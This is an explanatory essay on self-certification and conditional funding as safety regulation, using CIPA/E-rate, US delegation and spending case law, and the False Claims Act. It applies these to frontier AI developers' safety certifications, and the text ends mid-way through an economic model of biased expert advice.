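# Safety determinations made by regulated developers and enforced through conditional funding

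## Who decides that a rule has been met, and what follows if the decision is wrong

A safety law requires someone to define what counts as safe and someone to decide whether a particular school, hospital, aircraft or drug meets that definition. A government agency often does both, but legislatures also assign the second task, and sometimes part of the first, to the regulated party, a local body or a private inspector. Where public money is involved, legislatures can make funding conditional on the result. The recipient signs a statement that it meets the requirement, the government pays, and the recipient can lose its funding if the statement is false.

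Four questions describe any arrangement of this kind.

1. Who writes the *criterion*, the standard against which somebody judges the party or product?
2. Who makes the *determination*, the formal finding that the party or product does or does not meet the criterion?
3. Who may review the determination? A regulator that accepts another party's determination shows *deference* to it. The deference is partial if the regulator may still look behind the finding, and full if it may not.
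4. What does a false or missing determination cost? Under *conditional funding*, the government pays only recipients that meet stated requirements. The usual penalties are a *cut-off*, which ends the recipient's funding, and a *clawback*, which recovers money the recipient already has.

A short description of a law can leave out who writes the safety criterion, who applies it, or when anyone checks the result. "The industry regulates itself," for example, could describe two arrangements that fail in different ways. Companies might write their own criterion, or they might apply the government's criterion with nobody checking until something goes wrong.

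### From government approval to the unreviewed signature

The main forms line up by how much of the decision the government keeps.

| Form | Who makes the determination | Government review | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A public agency | The agency decides for itself | The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new drug |
| Delegated finding | Company staff acting for the agency | The agency may take the decision back | Boeing engineers make findings about Boeing aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration |
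| Private finding | A private body with government approval | Usually partial | A hospital with accreditation from the Joint Commission, a private body, counts as meeting Medicare's conditions |
| Self-certification with review | The regulated party | After the fact | Carmakers certify their own cars, and the government tests some of them later |
| Self-certification without review | The regulated party | None | A school board decides what online matter is "inappropriate for minors" |

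*Self-certification* is a regulated party's signed statement that it meets a requirement, which the government accepts without prior approval. The hospital in the table has *deemed status*, which means the law treats it as compliant because an approved private body has found it so. *Subdelegation*, which applies to the upper half of the table, is the legal term for an agency passing on decision power that Congress gave it. Whether a court will allow subdelegation is a separate question from whether it works.

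The table's order is not a ranking of safety. A public agency with too few staff may look less closely than a private inspector who visits every year. Errors can also be expensive in systems low in the table, as when a carmaker has to recall a million cars.

### How the Children's Internet Protection Act divides the work

The school board example in the last row comes from the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Congress passed in December 2000. It is a useful case to study because Congress used two different designs within a few pages and tied a large sum of funding to both.

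The funding comes from E-rate, a programme that Congress established in 1996 and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees. It gives schools and libraries discounts of 20% to 90% on telecommunications and internet service, with deeper discounts for poorer and rural places. Lawmakers defending the programme in 2026 said it had provided more than $69 billion in total and helped over 158,000 schools and libraries in 2025 (MeriTalk, *Congressional Democrats Urge FCC to Withdraw Proposal to Eliminate E-Rate*). It is the fifth-largest source of federal funding for schools (Meltzer, 2026, *Trump’s support for AI in schools could be undercut by his own...*). A school can avoid CIPA's E-rate conditions by declining the discount, but a school that pays only a tenth of its internet bill has a strong reason to keep certifying compliance.

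Those conditions are now in section 254 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, as amended through 2016. Congress itself defined which pictures must be blocked. A school that takes the discount for internet access or internal connections must run a filter against visual depictions that are obscene, that are child pornography or, when someone under 17 is using the computer, that are harmful to minors. The definitions of obscenity and child pornography come from federal criminal law. A picture is "harmful to minors" if it meets all three parts of a separate test: taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in nudity, sex or excretion; it shows sexual acts, sexual contact or a lewd exhibition of the genitals in a way that is patently offensive with respect to what is suitable for minors; and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. A photograph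 in a medical textbook, a gambling site or a page of racist text would fall outside that definition.

Anything else a parent might object to comes under the vaguer heading of "inappropriate matter." Each school or library must adopt an internet safety policy, after public notice and at least one public hearing or meeting, that addresses minors' access to such matter as well as issues such as hacking, chat rooms and the disclosure of personal information. Congress set no criterion for what is inappropriate for minors and left that decision to the school board, library or other responsible authority. Under section 254(l)(2), no federal agency may establish criteria for the decision, review it, or consider the local authority's criteria in administering the discounts. Without the last prohibition, the FCC could have left the local decision alone but refused money to boards whose standards it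 disliked.

So the local decision gets full deference, but it obliges the school to do very little. Schools must filter only the pictures that federal law defines. For inappropriate matter, a school needs a policy that addresses the subject, and on a plain reading its board could decide that nothing beyond the federal categories is inappropriate and still certify truthfully.

The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC) runs E-rate for the FCC, and its guidance for applicants, *CIPA*, sets out how to certify compliance. The authority that runs the school or library signs a form each funding year. If another body receives the bill, that body collects the signed forms and certifies that it has them. In its first year, an applicant may certify that it is only "undertaking actions" to comply. A staff meeting agenda that lists CIPA as a topic can serve as proof of such action, and USAC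 does not ask to see the proof at filing. The applicant must comply by the second year unless state or local procurement rules prevent it, and by the third year that exception no longer applies.

The government does not inspect the filter before the discount starts, but an auditor may ask about it afterwards. USAC tells schools what to keep on file for at least ten years: the policy, evidence of the public notice and meeting, a description of the filter, and reports or logs showing that the filter worked during the funding year. The government therefore defers only partly to a school's own judgment about filtering. The FCC may also require any school to submit its safety policy for review.

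The FCC can also interpret the federal terms. After Congress added a duty to teach pupils about appropriate online behaviour, the FCC (2011) wrote the duty into its rules. In the same order, it concluded that social networking sites are not in themselves harmful to minors, so schools need not block them to get the discount. The FCC's draft *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026) recounts this and describes the agency's reading of "its computers", under which CIPA covers devices the school or library owns but not a pupil's own phone on the same E-rate network. The FCC could make these large choices about the rule's meaning because they concern the federal half of the criterion.

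The penalties in the U.S. Code are milder than the word "clawback" suggests. A school that knowingly fails to submit its certification loses the discount until it submits one. A school that certifies and then knowingly fails to run its computers accordingly must repay the funds and discounts it received for the period the certification covered. It can become eligible again by fixing the problem and sending the FCC evidence, but nothing in the text suggests that this cancels the debt. Both clauses apply only to knowing failures, so they don't cover honest mistakes. The repayment clause also mentions only the certifications about filtering and enforcement. Congress did not expressly require repayment for a poor decision about what matter is inappropriate, which makes sense because it had barred every federal agency from judging those decisions.

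In practice, USAC also lets recipients correct minor errors before it recovers any money. A school that did everything required but left an item out of its written policy can add the item, and a school that has lost the record of its public meeting can hold another meeting.

### The 1999 bill

Congress had considered a version that left the decision entirely to the local authority. The U.S. Senate's *Childrens’ Internet Protection Act* (1999), bill S. 97, began in January of that year as a short text under which schools and libraries would filter material "deemed to be harmful to minors". No federal agency could set criteria for the local authority's decision or review it. By August the Senate Commerce Committee had replaced the whole text. In *Senate Report 106-141*, the committee described the purpose as protecting children from obscene material, child pornography "or other material deemed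 inappropriate for minors".

| | S. 97, January 1999 | S. 97, August 1999 | CIPA, December 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criterion | The local authority, for all "harmful" material | Congress names obscenity and child pornography; the local authority may add more | Congress defines both of those and "harmful to minors"; the local authority decides what else is "inappropriate" |
| Who makes the determination | School or library authority | School or library authority | School or library authority |
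| Federal review | None of what counts as harmful | None of the determinations a school makes for its certification | None of what counts as inappropriate; auditors may check the filtering |
| Cost of failure | Immediate repayment of all E-rate assistance | Repayment of discounts for the period of a knowing failure; no penalty after a good-faith effort | Loss of the discount for knowingly failing to certify; repayment for the certified period for knowingly failing to comply |

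Under the January version of the bill, a school that failed to meet the requirements would have had to repay all the E-rate assistance it had ever received, even if it did not know of the failure, and it would have had no way to correct the problem. But a school that defines harm for itself can hardly breach its own definition, so the penalty would have fallen almost entirely on schools that had no filter or had not sent in the form. The size of a penalty matters less than whether anyone can show that the determination was wrong, and to show that, someone outside the school needs a criterion to judge it against.

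By the time CIPA passed, Congress had set a standard for the worst material and dropped the committee's good-faith defence. It had also narrowed the ban on federal review so that it covered only decisions about what is inappropriate. The final law left less to local decision than the January bill and was much easier to enforce.

### Why a legislature would give the decision away

In this case, the decision is probably left to local authorities mainly because towns disagree about values, such as what a twelve-year-old should read. Any national list would offend a large part of the country. A school board works for voters who live with the result, and the compulsory public meeting gives parents a chance to object before the policy takes effect. Local staff also know their own pupils and networks. When the FCC first wrote rules for the Act, it concluded that local authorities were best placed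 to choose the filters and policies for their communities.

Federal review of every policy would also take far more labour than accepting a signed certification, which takes almost none. If each of the 158,000 schools and libraries on E-rate had its own policy, one federal examiner clearing ten every working day would need more than sixty years to review them all once. Districts share policies, so the actual number is smaller, but it is still large.

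The First Amendment is another reason for local decisions. A federal agency that could declare lawful speech inappropriate would invite a lawsuit. Congress reduced that risk by limiting its own mandate to legally defined categories and leaving the rest to local bodies. The Supreme Court later upheld the Act as it applied to libraries.

A legislature that leaves these decisions to local authorities first gives up knowledge of how they are made. CIPA is a quarter of a century old, yet in its draft of June 2026 the FCC asked whether local authorities make informed decisions about what is inappropriate, whether they hold the required public meetings, and whether the FCC should collect their policies. It noted that many schools and libraries base their policies on templates from other organisations, or rely on them entirely, and asked whether the templates meet even CIPA's minimum requirements.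 The FCC did not report findings on these questions or count the bad policies. But if a board adopts a template without reading it, whoever wrote the template has made the decision, and the local judgement that justified the design never took place.

A signed certification is also weak evidence that a filter works. The same draft cites a 2023 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media group, in which teenagers reported seeing pornography during the school day, including on school-owned devices. Some of that would happen under any system because filters miss some material, but a regulator that relies on signatures has trouble telling an imperfect filter from one that isn't running.

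The legislature's choice also binds later regulators. On 25 June 2026 the FCC voted to open a broad review of E-rate, which its chairman presented as a response to rising screen time and falling test scores, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Clears E-Rate Review, Local Permit Shot Clock Proposal* (2026). Section 254(l)(2) blocked the simplest remedy. In the draft for that vote, the FCC asked whether too much screen time could itself count as "inappropriate for minors", and whether it could offer schools guidance without setting criteria. It conceded in a footnote that any review of safety policies would have to leave the local decision about content alone.

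The FCC had more freedom to question the subsidy. It noted that demand for E-rate has run below the programme's $5.2 billion cap, with an estimated $3.5 billion for the 2026 funding year, and asked whether to limit the programme or end it. More than a hundred members of Congress objected that cutting E-rate "is not a child-safety measure", according to MeriTalk. Their objection has merit because a school that loses the discount no longer has to certify anything to keep it, so ending E-rate would also end the filtering condition that Congress attached to it. The review was still open in mid-November, when Neenan (2026) reported in *Pallone Joins Senate Dems in Opposition to E-Rate Cuts* that schools and libraries were continuing to defend the programme.

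### The same design for artificial intelligence

Lawmakers are now applying much of this design to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (the exact definition varies by law). These developers typically publish a *safety framework*, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The framework usually contains *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A common example is the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Some new statutes and bills build on these documents, so the developer writes much of the criterion and also decides whether its own model meets it. The arguments from knowledge and cost apply well here, because developers have the models, the test results and most of the people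 who can interpret them, and a technical standard that a legislature fixed today might be out of date within a year. The argument from local values is much weaker, because parents can vote out a school board, while the people whom a dangerous model might harm mostly have no say in the company that built it. A frontier developer also does not obviously depend on public money as a poor school district depends on its internet discount, so it is much less clear what a government could take away from a developer that judged its own model wrongly.

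## What American statutes and courts permit

For an arrangement like CIPA's, delegation rules limit who may make a determination in the government's place, and spending law limits the conditions Congress may attach to funding. The False Claims Act, the main federal statute against cheating the government, determines much of the penalty for a false certification. A court that upholds an arrangement has found only that it is legal, and judges seldom hear evidence about whether it makes anyone safer.

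### When an agency may rely on an outsider's finding

The leading ruling on agencies that hand over their own decisions is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulators.

In 1996 Congress wanted new telephone companies to compete with the old local monopolies, so it gave the FCC power to make the monopolies lease out parts of their networks. In determining which parts, the FCC had to consider whether a rival without access would be "impaired" in offering its service. Courts rejected its first two attempts, the second partly because the FCC had applied one broad finding to very different local markets. On its third attempt, the FCC found that rivals everywhere were impaired without access to the switches that serve homes and small businesses, then let state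 utility commissions make exceptions market by market. The states had almost unlimited discretion to define a market. A company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did not promise to give one.

The FCC argued that it could delegate the decision because Congress had not forbidden it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that reasoning only for delegation to an agency's own subordinates. To hand a decision to an outsider, whether a state or a private company, an agency needs affirmative evidence that Congress authorised it. The court reasoned that when an outsider decides, the public can no longer tell whom to hold responsible, and the outsider may pursue aims that differ from those of the agency and Congress.

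The FCC cited older cases in which courts had let outsiders take part in an agency's decisions. The judges answered that in those cases the agency had still made the decision itself. An agency may make someone else's approval a condition of its own permission if the two are reasonably connected. On Fire Island in New York, for instance, the federal superintendent could refuse a beach-driving permit to anyone who lacked a similar permit from the neighbouring town. An agency may also use outsiders to gather facts. One agency hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centres but kept the final say on which to certify. An agency may also take outsiders' advice, provided it doesn't "rubber-stamp" that advice.

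In one of those older cases, which comes close to deemed status, a federal board that certified pension actuaries let applicants pass a private actuarial society's exam instead of the board's own. The court allowed this shortcut to meeting one of the board's requirements because the board still supervised the whole process. The state telephone commissions had a much larger role, deciding almost the entire question of whether a statutory requirement had been met, with no assurance of timely federal review.

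Stephenson writes in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023) that the earlier law seemed "a confusing mess" to him as a new law clerk, and that the 2004 opinion gave it order. The FCC had also asked for the deference that courts then gave to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The judges refused, and an agency would be even less likely to get it now, because the Supreme Court abandoned that general rule of deference in 2024.

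Congress can cure this defect by authorizing the delegation in a statute, as it did for the Federal Aviation Administration's use of company engineers, for hospital accreditation under Medicare, and for school boards under the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA). The 2004 ruling is therefore a risk mainly to agencies that delegate without statutory authorization.

### How far Congress may delegate to private bodies

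The Constitution limits what even a clear statute can delegate to a private actor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) states that the government may not give such an actor unsupervised governmental authority.

The best-known source of the limits on delegating regulatory power to private parties is Carter v. Carter Coal (1936). Under the law at issue, if producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal and representatives of more than half its miners agreed on maximum working hours, those limits bound every producer that had joined the industry code. Joining was formally voluntary, but Congress taxed coal sales at 15% and gave back 90% of the tax to producers who joined. The Supreme Court regarded this as a penalty on those who stayed out. It struck the law down and called the arrangement delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because the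 people who wrote the rules had business interests that might conflict with those of the people who had to obey them.

Congress tried again in 1937 with a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority. Since then, courts have asked whether the private body is subordinate to a public one.

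The Supreme Court applied the test to E-rate's funding in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). E-rate draws on the Universal Service Fund, which telecommunications companies pay into every quarter. USAC, the private company that administers the fund, makes the financial projections that the FCC uses to calculate each company's share. The challengers argued that Congress had given too much power to the FCC, which had then given too much to USAC. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, disagreed in 2023 and found USAC "wholly subordinate" to the FCC, as *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2025) recounts. The full Fifth Circuit then ruled for the challengers.

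The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and used USAC "only for non-binding advice", according to the summary on SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers’ Research*. The FCC appoints USAC's board, approves its budget and can review its actions afresh. It can also review and revise USAC's figures before they take effect, as Venable's *Enduring Delegations* (2025) notes. The Court described USAC as "just doing arithmetic". Justice Jackson doubted in a concurrence that the rule on delegating power to private bodies should exist as a separate doctrine, but the majority applied it.

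The ruling does not directly address self-certification, because nobody in the case had challenged a school's decisions. It does suggest that a private role can survive a legal challenge only if the agency has the power to change the private body's work before that work binds anyone, though the agency need not use that power often.

In 2020 Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the corporation's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the policy. The Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional in 2022, and within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. The Fifth and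 Sixth Circuits both accepted that this fixed the constitutional problem with the corporation's rule-writing.

Courts have split over enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (June 2026), Judge Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit, held the enforcement provisions invalid on their face. The corporation may investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and sue for injunctions without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a fine later, but by default the penalty applies in the meantime, and the FTC has no part in the lawsuits. In one case, investigators searched the trailer of a veterinarian who had forgotten to remove two buckets of a newly banned substance. He was fined $5,000 and banned for 14 months, and the FTC declined to hear his appeal. By June 2026, the corporation had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

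The Sixth Circuit, which covers four states from Michigan to Tennessee, had upheld the same provisions. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes the court's 2023 test, which allows a private entity to aid a federal body "that retains authority over the implementation of federal law". The court rejected a challenge to the whole statute because the FTC could use its power over the rules to forbid overbroad subpoenas, for example, or to require approval before a lawsuit. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* reports that the court reconsidered the case in light of Consumers' Research and again rejected the challenge to enforcement in December 2025.

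The judges disagree about whether the FTC has this reserve power. Duncan thought that an agency could not use a rule to rearrange duties that Congress had assigned by statute. Consumers' Research supports him on one point, since USAC's figures could not take effect without the FCC, whereas the racing corporation's fines can take effect without the FTC. But the Sixth Circuit is right that Congress worded the FTC's authority very broadly, and it seems odd to strike down a statute before the FTC has tried to use that authority.

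Another objection to the corporation concerns how its directors are appointed. The challengers in Gulf Coast Racing v. Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the directors needed the kind of appointment that the Constitution prescribes for federal officers (listed in the docket tracker Supreme Court Report). The Fifth Circuit had held that they did not, because the corporation is private. The Cato Institute, in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that the directors are officers because they hold significant federal power, whatever the corporation's legal form. If the challengers win on that point, the ruling could also apply to private regulators that pass the subordination test.

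Courts treat private bodies more favourably when people choose to come under their authority. In *Navarro v. United States Center for SafeSport* (2026), the Fourth Circuit found that SafeSport, a nonprofit that investigates accusations of abuse in Olympic sports, is not a state actor and so did not owe accused athletes constitutional due process. According to Courthouse News' *Fourth Circuit affirms SafeSport’s role as Olympic watchdog*, the court stressed that SafeSport has power only over people who voluntarily join amateur sports organisations. Recipients of public money also accept its conditions by choice, at least formally, and the spending cases largely concern how real that choice is.

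### Conditions on money for states

Congress can pay a state to run a federal programme but cannot order it to. In Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities sued over its terrible conditions. They relied on the "bill of rights" in a federal grant statute, which mentioned appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Supreme Court held that these words did not bind Pennsylvania. It compared a federal grant to a contract, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms, so Congress must state any condition on the money unambiguously. Pennsylvania had received about $1.6 million under the programme in 1976, far less than the treatment would have cost, which the Court took as further evidence that Congress had not meant to impose the duty.

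South Dakota v. Dole (1987) turned several such principles into a test. Congress had told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from any state where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer. The Court upheld the condition and set out what Congress must satisfy:

- The spending must serve the general welfare, a question on which courts defer heavily to Congress.
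- The condition must be unambiguous, as Pennhurst requires.
- It must relate to the federal interest in the programme.
- It must not lead the state to do something unconstitutional.
- The financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

The Court thought the drinking age was closely enough related to highways because young people drove across state lines to drink. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point. She would have let Congress set conditions on how a state builds its highways, but thought a rule for all drinkers under 21 had too little to do with the roads. Courts have not adopted her view so far, and the relatedness test remains easy to pass.

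The Supreme Court first found a federal spending condition unconstitutionally coercive in National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius (2012), the case on President Obama's health law. Congress had required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. Seven justices found this unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head" and argued that the expansion was in effect a new programme, which states could not have foreseen when they joined the old one.

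| | South Dakota v. Dole | NFIB v. Sebelius |
|---|---|---|
| What the state had to do | Raise its drinking age to 21 | Cover a large new group under Medicaid |
| Money at risk | 5% of certain highway funds | All federal Medicaid funds |
| Share of the state's total budget | Under 0.5% | Over 10% for an average state |
| Result | Upheld | Congress may withhold only the new money |

The share at risk in the Medicaid case was more than twenty times as large. The Court did not say where between the two figures a threat becomes coercive, so it is unclear whether a threat to 3% of a state's budget would be allowed. Roberts also relied on the fact that the threat tied existing funding to a new programme, so the case is even harder to read as a percentage rule. A condition that puts only new money at risk should usually be safe.

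Congress wrote the condition in all of these cases. An agency or president who adds a condition also needs authority from Congress to do so. Whether that authority exists is an open question for the 2025 executive order that ties broadband money to states' AI laws, and in recent litigation over universities' grants.

### Conditions on money for libraries, charities and companies

Companies and charities have no state sovereignty to protect, so they cannot use the compulsion argument in the form that succeeded in the Medicaid case. Their strongest constitutional objections usually concern speech.

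The American Library Association challenged the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which requires public libraries to install internet filters if they accept certain federal funds. Because filters block some lawful pages by mistake, the association argued that Congress was paying libraries to violate their patrons' First Amendment rights. A three-judge trial court agreed in 2002, but the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in United States v. American Library Association (2003), without a majority opinion. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, applied South Dakota v. Dole and asked whether a library would violate the Constitution if it chose to install the filter itself. He thought it would not, because libraries have always selected their collections and most exclude pornography. He added that adults could ask a librarian to turn the filter off.

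Rehnquist also rejected the claim that Congress was penalising libraries that wanted unfiltered access. A library could still offer it without the federal discount, and Congress had merely declined to pay for it. Justices Kennedy and Breyer provided the other two votes on narrower grounds, both relying on how easily an adult could have a page unblocked or the filter disabled. Kennedy said a patron could still sue if a particular library did not act on such a request quickly. The ruling therefore upholds CIPA as written but leaves room for challenges to how a library applies it.

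The Court reached the opposite result in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013). Congress funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, barred them from using the money to promote prostitution, and required most of them to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court struck down the policy requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government may decide which activities its money supports, but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. The requirement did this because a group that had to profess the belief as its own could not drop it when spending private donations.

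The boundary is hard to draw, and Justice Scalia attacked it in his dissent. He saw the requirement as a reasonable way to choose partners who shared the programme's aims. A condition on speech is much safer legally if Congress limits it to the funded work. Conditions on conduct, such as keeping a laboratory locked or testing a product, raise fewer problems.

### The cost of a false certification

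Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 after contractors cheated the Union army. A person who knowingly presents a false claim for federal money, or knowingly uses a false statement material to one, owes three times the government's damages plus a penalty, now five figures, for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a recipient that avoids learning the truth can still be liable. A recipient that quickly reports its own violation and cooperates may pay double damages instead.

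Under the False Claims Act, a private person, often an employee, may sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, generally 15% to 30%. This matters a great deal for self-certification, because staff may know that a statement is false long before an auditor does. Duncan notes that the government can take over a case, veto a settlement or have the case dismissed, and contrasts these powers with the FTC's weak control over the horse-racing corporation. Whistleblowers cannot use the Act to sue a state, but they can sue local governments.

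E-rate falls within the False Claims Act, at least for the years at issue in Wisconsin Bell v. United States ex rel. Heath (2025). A telecommunications auditor had accused Wisconsin Bell of overcharging schools. The company argued that it had made no false claim on the government because the money came from private carriers. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the Treasury had put more than $100 million into the fund. If a school district took $100,000 in discounts after knowingly certifying a filter it never installed, and a court treated the whole discount as the government's loss, the district would owe $300,000 plus penalties. Under CIPA's own repayment clause, it would owe only the $100,000.

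A false statement triggers this liability only if it is material, and the main authority on materiality is Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager on Massachusetts Medicaid, was treated at a mental health clinic for several years. She had a bad reaction to a drug the clinic prescribed for bipolar disorder and died of a seizure in 2009. Her parents learned that few of the staff who had treated her had the required licences or supervision. The woman who diagnosed her called herself a psychologist, but her doctorate came from an unaccredited internet college. The clinic had billed Medicaid with codes for particular kinds of therapy and staff.

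The clinic's owner argued that it had never expressly certified compliance with the staffing rules. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not a complete defence, because a claim that describes specific services can be a misleading half-truth if it omits the breach of an important requirement. But the Court also set a demanding standard for materiality. The government cannot make a rule material just by labelling it a condition of payment, and a minor breach is not enough. Regular refusal to pay when the government learns of a certain breach is evidence that the requirement is material, while payment in full despite knowing of the breach is "very strong evidence" that it is not.

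An agency can weaken the law it relies on if it keeps paying recipients it knows have failed to comply, because those payments become later defendants' best evidence that the requirements did not matter to the agency. An agency that never checks compliance avoids creating this evidence, since the Court referred to actual knowledge, but it also has no record of refusing payment to show that the requirements matter.

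The defendant must also have known that the statement was false. In United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu (2023), pharmacies had reported their "usual and customary" drug prices, a somewhat ambiguous phrase. The Court held that their knowledge depended on what they believed at the time. If they thought their reports were false, they could not escape liability by finding a reasonable interpretation of the phrase afterwards. A vague criterion therefore protects a recipient less when its own emails show that it believed its statement was false.

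### A developer's finding that unlocks federal money

Suppose Congress set up a fund to give frontier developers research money and computing time. A developer could draw on the fund once it certified that its newest model poses "no unacceptable risk" under its own safety framework. No agency could set criteria for that finding or review it. A developer that knowingly made a false certification would have to repay what it received.

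Congress wrote this scheme, so it avoids the problem in the 2004 telephone case. The problem would arise if Congress had told the Secretary of Commerce to fund only models that the Secretary determined to be safe, and the Secretary had then treated each developer's finding as conclusive. The Secretary would be repeating the FCC's mistake, but deferring to an interested company instead of a state commission. Under that statute, the Secretary could lawfully require the developer's finding as one condition, study the developer's test results and then decide whether the model is safe.

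The ban on federal review could be challenged under the private delegation cases. The government's best reply is that the developer exercises no public power. It decides only whether it can sign a form, much as a taxpayer does, while the coal producers in the 1936 case made rules for their competitors. That reply is fairly strong if the finding only opens the fund. It is much weaker if the finding also exempts the developer from state safety laws, because a private company would then be removing other people's legal protection.

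A January 2026 court brief in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026) makes nearly this argument against Kalshi, an exchange that takes bets on sporting events. Kalshi certifies its own contracts under federal law and contends that state gambling law cannot then apply to them. The brief calls this an unlawful delegation to an interested party. This is one side's argument, and no court has to accept it, but a challenger to our imagined statute would probably start there. CIPA would do little to help defend the statute because it leaves the unreviewable decision largely to local public authorities. Congress could reduce the risk by letting an agency reject or change a finding before any money moves, as the FCC can with USAC's figures.

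A funding condition of "no unacceptable risk" would also be open to challenge. Pennhurst concerned a state, but in Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller (2022) the Supreme Court applied the same contract reasoning to a private physiotherapy business that took federal funds. A developer told to repay its funding could therefore argue that it never had clear notice of what the phrase required. It could not argue that it was coerced, as the states did in NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), however much it wanted the money. States could make that argument again if Congress instead paid them to accept developers' findings in place of their own safety rules, and the share of each state's budget at stake would then matter.

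The First Amendment would probably permit a funding condition that requires developers to test the funded model and report the results. Congress would have a harder time defending a requirement that each developer adopt a public position on the dangers of AI, because that would also bind the company's speech outside the funded project.

The certification would be the hardest part of the statute to enforce. If a developer writes its own framework and lets its executives judge what is "unacceptable", a prosecutor would have to prove that the executives did not believe what they signed. Congress could make the certification easier to test by requiring the developer to certify that it ran named tests on the final version of the model, that the scores fell below stated limits, and that it gave the agency every result. An engineer who had seen a failing score could then show a court which statement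 was false.

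## What formal models predict

The case for letting a regulated party make its own determination depends mostly on how much more it knows than the government and how far its goals differ from the public's. Economists have a standard model of this trade-off. If public funding depends on the determination, a simpler calculation shows when the threat of losing that funding will make a recipient comply.

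### Letting a biased expert decide

In a simple example, a regulator must give each new type of crane a rated load, the most it may lift. The right rating is equally likely to be any figure between 10 and 20 tonnes. The maker knows the right figure from its own tests, but the regulator doesn't. If the rating is too high, the crane may collapse, and if it is too low, builders pay for strength they can't use. The maker wants a rating somewhat above the right one, because a higher-rated crane sells for more.

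Ratings are measured on a scale where 10 tonnes is 0 and 20 tonnes is 1, so one tonne is 0.1. The right rating is θ, the rating the crane gets is y, and the maker's bias, b, is how far above the right rating the maker would like y to be. The regulator's loss is (y − θ)², so an error of two tonnes in either direction counts four times as much as an error of one tonne. The maker's loss is (y − θ − b)². Krishna and Morgan (2004) point out in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* that economists often choose these assumptions because they are easy to work with.

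If the regulator delegates, the maker rates every crane at θ + b, which is too high by b, and the regulator's loss is b².

If the regulator decides without information, its best choice is the midpoint, 15 tonnes. Its average loss is then the variance of a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegation is better if b² is below 1/12, meaning a bias below about 0.29, or 2.9 tonnes. The regulator should therefore delegate when the maker's bias is smaller than the typical error the regulator would make by rating every crane at 15 tonnes.

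The regulator could also ask the maker for the right figure and keep the decision. But if it believed whatever it heard, the maker of a 14-tonne crane with a one-tonne bias would say 15. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an expert in this position will in effect report only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

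Take the case of two messages, "low" and "high", with the dividing line at x. On hearing "low" the regulator picks the middle of the lower interval, x/2, and on hearing "high" it picks (1 + x)/2. For the messages to be honest, a maker whose crane sits exactly on the line must have no reason to prefer one to the other. Its ideal rating, x + b, must therefore fall halfway between the two choices:

x + b = 1/4 + x/2, so x = 1/2 − 2b.

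The line between "low" and "high" reports, x = 1/2 − 2b, is above zero only if the maker's bias b is below 1/4. With a larger bias, the maker would always say "high" and the regulator would learn nothing. An interval of length L adds L³/12 to the average loss, so the two intervals together give [x³ + (1 − x)³]/12, which simplifies to 1/48 + b².

With a one-tonne bias, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 13 tonnes. The regulator rates "low" cranes at 11.5 tonnes and "high" ones at 16.5. A maker with a 13-tonne crane wants a rating of 14, exactly halfway between the two. The loss from advice is about 0.031, three times the loss from delegation. When the bias is below 1/12, the maker can credibly use three or more messages, but under these assumptions advice never beats delegation. The regulator also can't count on getting even this much information. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022)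 notes that there is always another equilibrium in which the expert's messages carry no information and the regulator ignores them.

| What the regulator does | Loss | b = 0.1 (1 tonne) | b = 0.35 (3.5 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
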